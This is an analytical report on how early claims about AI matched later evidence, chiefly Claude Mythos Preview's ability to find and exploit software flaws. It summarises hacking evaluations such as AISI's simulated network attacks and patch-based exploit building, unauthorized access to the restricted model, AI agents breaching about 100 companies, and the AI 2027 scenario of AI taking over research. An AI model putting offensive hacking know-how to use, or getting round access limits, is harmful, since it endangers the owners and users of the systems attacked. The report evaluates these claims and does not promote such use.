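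Unemployment, a broader measure, shows even less of an effect. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that from 2022 to 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The review uses a different measure of exposure.

### Devin, the "AI software engineer"

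The start-up Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Devin was an agent, meaning it could carry out a programming job over many steps by itself. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe and an investor in Cognition, had tried it and called it "very impressive in practice". Cognition also reported that Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of real software problems, compared with about 2% for the best earlier system working without help.

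The research company Answer.AI used the released product for a month and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of 20 tasks, Devin completed three and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but 15% is close to the benchmark score Cognition reported. Someone who relied on that score rather than the job title would have had a good idea of what to expect.

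Commercial use came later, and Cognition reported that Devin's annualized revenue grew from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025. Devin's label was too generous for the product that Collison tried, but the failures in early 2025 didn't mean that businesses wouldn't pay for such agents.

### Why capability and use separate

In March 2026 Anthropic compared the tasks language models could speed up in theory with the tasks people used its own chatbot for. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical work, but actual use affected only 33%. The data exclude use of other companies' models, so the true gap may be smaller.

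Price and reliability explain part of the gap between expectations and later use. Devin cost $500 a month when it went on general sale, too much for casual experiments. Reliability matters because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a model does an hour's task in five minutes, but one result in five is useless and has to be redone by hand, which adds an average of 12 minutes per task. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average total is 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes, a large saving. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 57 minutes and the model is hardly worth using.

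People often check AI output. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* cites research by the software company Workday in which reviewing AI-generated content canceled out much of the time employees had saved. AI systems that write up doctors' notes still need a physician's oversight because they occasionally make mistakes. Rules about who may give medical or legal advice can keep human review in place even after a model has become more accurate.

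A model also needs access to a firm's records and software. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of all US work tasks, and that software built around it would raise this to between 47% and 56%. Building that software and learning new habits take time. In a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by the consulting firm Section, two-thirds of ordinary employees said AI saved them no more than two hours a week, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight. Executives may have work better suited to AI, or they may overestimate how much time it saves them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

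A hypothetical example shows how a large exposure figure can lead to such a small saving. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on tasks that a model could do in half the time. Using the model for all of those tasks would save ten hours. Using it for only a third of them would save 3.3 hours. If checking the model's work takes half of that saved time, about 1.7 hours remain, which is within the range that most of Section's employees reported.

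The slowest change is to the organization. Firms bought personal computers in large numbers in the 1980s, but the economic gains didn't show up clearly until the late 1990s, after firms had retrained workers and reorganized. Measured productivity can fall at first, because people spend time on the new arrangements before they benefit from them. A person testing a model alone can't observe these effects.

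### What the adoption figures count

Published adoption rates for AI in the US range from about 20% to over 80%, mainly because the surveys count different things. The lowest rates come from the Census Bureau, whose survey counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Its rate was about 20% in mid-2026 and has since reached a quarter, according to *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

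The adoption rate can be much higher when firms are weighted by their number of employees. For example, a sample might contain 90 firms with ten employees each and ten firms with 500 each. If all the large firms and ten of the small ones use AI, 20% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 86% of the workers. Most of those workers may never use AI themselves.

Gallup asks employees about their own use of AI, and its latest figures are in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). McKinsey, a consulting firm, asks companies whether AI has had any effect on their operating profit, and its latest figures are in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

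| Source | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | About 25% | US firms using AI, each firm counted once |
| Gallup | 53% | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year |
| Gallup | 16% | US employees who use AI at work every day |
| McKinsey | 37%, unchanged | Surveyed companies reporting any effect on operating profit |

McKinsey's 37% is higher than the Census Bureau's 25% only because McKinsey doesn't survey a representative sample of US firms. The difference between Gallup's two figures is more informative, because a forecast that half of American workers would be using AI by late 2026 would be right if "using" meant a few times a year but badly wrong if it meant every day.

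Companies find it harder to profit from AI than to use it. In a survey of 4,454 chief executives published by the accounting firm PwC in January 2026, only 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, while 56% said they were getting no benefit from it.

### Normal technology, or something faster

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will be adopted slowly and compares it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people decide to use those products, and firms and laws change in response. Rapid progress at the first stage doesn't mean the last will be quick. For example, factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until their owners redesigned the building and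 the work around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further in risky fields such as medicine.

If they are right, people with early access will tend to expect impact too soon, however well they judge capability, because inventors and testers work in the faster stages of the process.

The best evidence against overestimation is revenue growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calls revenue the measure of AI that is hardest to game, since customers wouldn't keep paying more for something useless. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, a 15-fold rise over two years. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

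Anthropic grew fastest. Its revenue run rate, meaning current sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $9 billion in 2025. In the first three months of 2026 its revenue tripled, a pace that would multiply it by 81 if it continued for a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Todd doubted that this growth could last, because there weren't enough computer chips to serve so many customers.

Revenue growth is good evidence that many people find AI worth buying. It's weaker evidence that AI has changed how the economy works, because a firm's spending on AI counts as revenue right away, while any benefit to the firm may come later or never. Spending can also rise 15-fold while the share of firms using AI rises slowly, if programmers and technology companies that already use AI buy much more of it.

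Much depends on whether AI speeds up its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models might help build the software that makes these models useful. Today's coding agents already do some of that work. But they can't make hospitals trust the software or get legislatures to change the law, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for software companies and much stronger for hospitals and courts.

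### The Segway and the problem of memorable cases

Early enthusiasts also overestimated the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter that its inventor, Dean Kamen, unveiled in December 2001. Steve Jobs, who had seen it in advance, reportedly thought it was as important as the personal computer. John Doerr, who had invested in it, compared it to the internet. Kamen expected to be building 10,000 Segways a week by the end of 2002, according to *Wired*'s *Segway's Breakdown* (2003).

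When the company recalled every Segway in September 2006, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the total sold at about 23,500. Kamen had planned to make that many in less than two and a half weeks. The machine balanced as well as its admirers had said, but it cost about $5,000, most people could walk instead, and San Francisco banned it from the sidewalks.

| Release | Expectation | Outcome | Direction of error |
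|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, 2001 | 10,000 made a week by the end of 2002 | About 23,500 sold by September 2006 | Far too high |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Could enable mass fake news, spam and impersonation | No strong evidence of misuse after nine months; such misuse came with later models | Too high for GPT-2 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | At most 100,000 users in the first week | 1 million in five days | Far too low |
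| OpenAI's revenue, 2023 | $200 million | On track for about $1 billion | Too low |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 80% of US workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed | No widespread displacement by mid-2026; a 19% gap for young workers in exposed jobs | None, since it set no date for any effect |
| Devin, 2024 | An AI software engineer | 3 of 20 tasks completed; strong sales growth later | Too high at first |

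Counting the rows does not show that early users are usually too optimistic, because people tend to remember cases like the Segway and ChatGPT, where expectations were very wrong, and forget the many forecasts that were about right. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, said he had no special hopes for ChatGPT because the company had already had "so many launches, so many previews". Expecting little may have been the right forecast for most of them. To measure how often early users are wrong, a company would have to record staff forecasts for every product it launches over several years and publish them all, including those for forgotten products.

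## Claude Mythos Preview: early claims checked against later evidence

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and let only selected organizations use it. For two months, most other people could judge the model only by what Anthropic and those organizations reported. Their claims were mostly about software security flaws, and outsiders immediately disputed them. Such claims are easier to check than the Anthropic staff's estimate that the model made them four times as productive, because other programmers can examine a reported flaw and decide whether it is real.

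### What Anthropic and its partners claimed

Anthropic said in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Anthropic had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

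*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team put a program's source code on an isolated computer and asked many copies of the model to look for flaws, each starting from a different file. Another copy then screened the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The team also gave the model known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

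Logan Graham, who leads the team, told Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different", as quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. The team tested the model for about a month before publishing its claims, so the claims probably reflect more than the excitement of first use.

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a program with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. The program later added about 150 organizations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. On launch day, one of the partners, Amazon Web Services, announced that it was offering the model to selected customers and described it as "a fundamentally new model class" (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude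 Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026)). Amazon had an interest in praising the model because it was selling it.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from misusing it, and because it wanted to give defenders time to fix their software before other companies built similar models. Graham expected other companies to do so within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). He added that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, before the launch, the company had privately warned US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

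| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The model is far better than earlier ones at building exploits | Capability |
| It has found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws | Capability |
| Rivals will have similar models in 6 to 18 months | Timing |
| Large-scale attacks are much more likely in 2026 | Impact and timing |
| In the long run, such models will help defenders more than attackers | Impact, with no date |

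### The objections

Critics first pointed to the missing evidence. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the rest would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders would find some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes for some of the unpublished reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document that lets anyone check later that the text hasn't changed. It proves that a report existed in April, but not that the flaw it describes is real.

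CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported on April 16 that the security company VulnCheck could trace only one CVE, an entry in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, to Project Glasswing. Nine days was too short for many flaws to go through the usual process of repair and publication, so the count was weak evidence against Anthropic. Even after Anthropic published its first results, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

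The test conditions also favored the model. Anthropic chose the programs and focused on errors in how they use memory, partly because software can confirm these errors automatically and the team knew them well. This reduced false alarms, but a high success rate on memory errors may not carry over to other kinds of flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it, since somebody has already narrowed the search.

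Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that some people saw the limited release as posturing before Anthropic's expected IPO. *5 Takes on Mythos* counters that a company is unlikely to give up income from a model that cost over $1 billion to train just to create hype. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic planned to charge participants once their free credits ran out. A possible commercial motive is a good reason to distrust adjectives such as "unprecedented", but it doesn't help decide whether a given flaw exists.

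The Greek Courier's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026) compared Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos with OpenAI's temporary withholding of GPT-2 in 2019, which turned out to be several years too cautious. OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2's text, while Anthropic already had working exploits when it made its decision, and the maintainers of OpenBSD had already fixed the 27-year-old flaw. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic, though he too relied on its account of what the model could do.

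### Outside tests of capability

METR tested an early version of the model in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours (Tokenfeed). The interval is wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks were very long. METR (2026) warned in January that a time horizon is not how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish the tasks much faster than humans do. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, ran from under two hours to more than 20, which overlaps with the interval for Mythos Preview.

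METR's tasks cover software work in general, so the result supports Anthropic's view that the model was strong but provides little evidence about security. Some people took the result to mean that Mythos Preview was a smaller advance than expected, since Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that they were judging the early version, not the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Its author had used other test scores to predict about 40 hours for the April version, longer than METR could measure reliably.

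The UK's AISI tested the model's hacking ability directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, though it averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

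AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better still. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version AISI tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
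| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. If two equally good models make ten attempts each and succeed nine times in total, one of them will have at least six of the successes about 37% of the time. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

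Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into one index, which mostly measures how well models build exploits. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from Anthropic, which had also supported the development of two of the tests on which the model did especially well. But AISI's simulations also contributed to the result, and Epoch AI found that the model was clearly ahead at building exploits.

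Anthropic's staff were therefore right about the capability that had worried them most. Their main concern, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was that the model could turn separate flaws into a complete attack. The early sceptics were partly right too, because the version they were discussing was close to GPT-5.5. As with OpenAI's o3, people were arguing about two versions of a model under one name.

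### Finding flaws, and the scan of curl

The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations published. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, but those organizations had also begun spending far more on the search. Suppose a company finds ten flaws a month with an older model, then 30 with Mythos Preview on five times the budget. The older model might have found most of those 30 with the same budget.

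The partners' reports have the same problem. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in the browser two versions earlier. It considered Mythos Preview as good as elite researchers, but said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it credited several models, including OpenAI's.

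The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was promised access to the model but never received it. Someone with access scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report in May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, and he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

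Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it. In the previous eight to ten months, they had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including about a dozen for confirmed vulnerabilities. If older tools find 90 of a program's 100 flaws and those are fixed, a new tool that could have found those 90 and five more will find only five. It will look far worse than the older tools even though it is better. Most programs have had much less scrutiny than curl, so Mythos Preview should find more in them.

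The same example supports part of Stenberg's view, since the new tool's real advantage is only 95 flaws against 90. Although the curl scan is poor evidence about the model's ability, it is decent evidence that the model finds few additional flaws in software that people already check carefully with AI. That evidence comes from one scan by one operator, though, and more runs might have found more flaws. Anthropic's examples have the opposite weakness, because the company searched many programs and then described the most striking discoveries. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same unscanned code and the same budget.

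Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved mainly in how many of its reports were real and how well it identified the ones that mattered. Later evidence cast some doubt on its assessments of severity.

### From reported flaws to repaired ones

Anthropic published its first results on May 22 in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and counted 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had estimated.

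If the same share of the unchecked flaws is serious, the total in open-source code is 0.624 × 6,202, or nearly 3,900. Anthropic's own checks therefore support its claim of "thousands", though Anthropic had made the model's severity ratings look more accurate in April. Human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues took this to suggest that reviewers would confirm most of the remaining ratings too.

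In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public record of the open-source flaws almost five months after the launch. He compared the model's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. The model had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though some may be reluctant to call their own software dangerous. The early evidence led Anthropic to overestimate how severe the flaws were.

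There were far fewer repairs than discoveries. By then Anthropic had identified 26,153 suspected flaws, but only 2,736 appeared in the public record.

| Status in the public record | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Apparently not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the flaws it had checked were real, because withdrawals outnumbered fixes. The 245 withdrawals are consistent with that claim, since they make up about 9% of the 2,736 reports, roughly the error rate it implies. But maintainers hadn't settled most of the reports, so the share withdrawn could still rise. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, more than twice as many as the public record, and he couldn't reconcile the two.

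Finding thousands of flaws had only a small effect on open-source software in the first months because human reviewers and volunteer maintainers couldn't keep up. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic wrote in May that people's capacity to check and fix flaws had become the main limit on progress. Companies that could repair their own code moved faster, as Mozilla did with its 271 fixes.

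### The attack on HAWK

In July, Mythos Preview produced a result that went beyond the April claims. Working with one researcher, the model found an attack that effectively halved the strength of the keys in HAWK, a method of signing digital documents designed to resist future quantum computers, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

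Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving its strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2⁶⁴ steps, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers of HAWK withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

The attack exposed a weakness in HAWK's mathematical design, whereas the April announcement was about mistakes in finished software. People who had relied on the curl scan, or on Mozilla's remark that the model found only familiar kinds of flaw, would have underestimated the model. One success doesn't show how often the model could do this, because it may have failed on many other designs first. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack's practical impact was limited to preventing a future problem.

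### How soon rivals caught up

Graham's forecast of six to 18 months seemed wrong within weeks. On April 30, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some of the shorter exercises. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. If GPT-5.5 counts as a match, Graham's forecast was five to 17 months too long.

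However, AISI had used the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview for that comparison. The April version was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, so ordinary progress would have brought other companies to its level in about November 2026, near the early end of Graham's range. OpenAI was ahead of the trend with GPT-5.5, so it would probably have needed less time, perhaps four or five months. These dates are extrapolations. Epoch AI's estimate of the lead has an interval of three to 13 months, so the November date could fall anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

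Rivals caught up sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. By June, some open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). In August, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws that people had missed for over a decade in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites.

So the forecast was about right for the skill that most impressed Anthropic's team, but too long for the broader set of skills that readers probably had in mind. For those broader skills, Graham overestimated Anthropic's lead and underestimated everyone else's progress. Outsiders made a similar mistake if they believed the report, repeated by the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI was about six months behind.

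### Whether the feared attacks came

Fortune (2026) reported on April 23 that a small unauthorized group, including someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using Mythos Preview since its release despite the restriction on access. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks.

On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. Eighteen days later it publicly released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Either Anthropic's safeguards improved very quickly or its statement in May was too cautious. In October Anthropic opened a new program for security professionals that has three levels of access and includes its most capable models.

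There was no sign of a wave of attacks in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities newly known to have been exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. Only one of the 14 came from Project Glasswing. Garrity judged that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

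These figures are a weak test of Anthropic's warning. They count flaws that defenders had found and published, whereas Anthropic feared that attackers would find flaws themselves. Most of the period also came before any Mythos-class model was public. One worrying sign in the same data was that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

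The situation had changed by autumn. Over a few weeks starting September 25, one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. According to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), the hacker used DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, and paid about $5,000, or $50 per breach. In November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) warned that attackers had begun to let AI work without supervision. They use it to scan software updates, work out which flaw each update repairs, and attack computers that haven't installed the update yet, as Mancini (2026) reported in *The Hill*. Anthropic had shown in June that Mythos Preview could do this, when the model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security updates.

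AI agents still accounted for a small share of cyberattacks. Wilson (2026), in *The AI cyber threat is already here*, reports figures from Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, on attacks in which criminals steal data for sale or ransom. The company counted about 1,500 in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, there would be about 10,000 in all of 2026, 41% more than in 2025. Attacks grew by an average of about 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, so growth was only slightly faster than before. AI had not run any of the 2026 attacks by itself, though criminals may have used it for parts of the work.

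Anthropic privately warned that large-scale attacks were much more likely in 2026, and it was therefore right that the risk was rising. An attack of the kind it warned about, on 1,200 websites for $5,000, came within the year. But Anthropic named Mythos as the cause, and none of these reports links an attack to Mythos Preview. The autumn attackers used cheaper models that anyone could get, and they mostly exploited known flaws that had been left unfixed. By September, AI had not yet caused a sharp rise in the total number of attacks.

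Nobody knows how many attacks would have occurred if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Anthropic's partners fixed many flaws that attackers might have used, so the warning may have helped prevent what Anthropic predicted. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. It is equally weak evidence that the restriction worked, because GPT-5.5, which also had strict safeguards, was released without causing a catastrophe.

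The prediction that defenders will benefit most in the long run has no date, so it can't be scored yet. In the short run, defenders were finding flaws faster than they could safely repair them, a problem that Anthropic's April announcement had not described. US officials blamed rushed software updates for a series of failures in November that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries, grounded all US air traffic and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency.

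## Forecasting accuracy of people close to AI development and people outside it

Security researchers could check what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, but one model can't show whether people close to AI development usually overestimate it. That takes many forecasts on the same questions, recorded in advance with numbers and dates. Several such records exist for AI, but most compare AI specialists with skilled generalists, and none compares people who had early access to a model with similar people who didn't. These studies count both a university professor and an OpenAI engineer as AI experts, though perhaps only the engineer has tried an unreleased OpenAI model. The scores therefore show how accuracy varies with closeness to the field, which is only indirect evidence about early access.

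### AI specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 169 people answered questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as Hadshar described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). Roughly half were superforecasters, who have a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts but generally aren't specialists in the subject, and the rest were experts.

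By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
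| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Being close to the field may have raised the experts' forecasts, but they were still too low.

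Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

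In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The experts may have forecast AI better because they expect a lot from their own field and AI happened to move fast, rather than because they knew more.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much danger people expected by 2100, so forecasting test scores well is little reason to trust someone's views about the end of the century.

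Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. In 2016, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked twelve of their dates and found six too early and six too late. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the results and cited a 2021 analysis that had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

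The mistakes in the 2022 tournament happened because language models improved faster than most people expected. Since the four forecasts failed for the same reason, they are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than if they had failed for different reasons.

### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its monthly AI newsletter and X, to forecast the coming year. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyze the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these beliefs should be especially likely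 to overestimate the next year's progress.

| Question | Latest value given to forecasters | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench, problems from security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
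| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | +1.4 points |

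RE-Bench scores are scaled so that 0 is the performance of the model's starting code and 1 is that of human experts. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best known scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so some respondents worked from older scores than others.

The forecasters were too optimistic on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Those who expected a high score argued that companies trained their models hard for it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. On Cybench, many forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting a high score because it would look dangerous. They were wrong, but an employee might have known what companies would publish.

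AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much about skill. The forecasts were least accurate on weapons because many forecasters doubted that a model could meaningfully help a beginner make one.

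They also underestimated revenue. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. However, their forecast for the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's main problem was more than three times the actual figure. Epoch AI noted that this looks like technologists' usual mistake of overrating the importance of their technology, but also suspected that many people had just picked a small round number.

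Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those with longer timelines. The second group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

Bolder forecasts did overshoot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its main authors, had worked at OpenAI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo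 raised the figure to about 75%, or 16 months.

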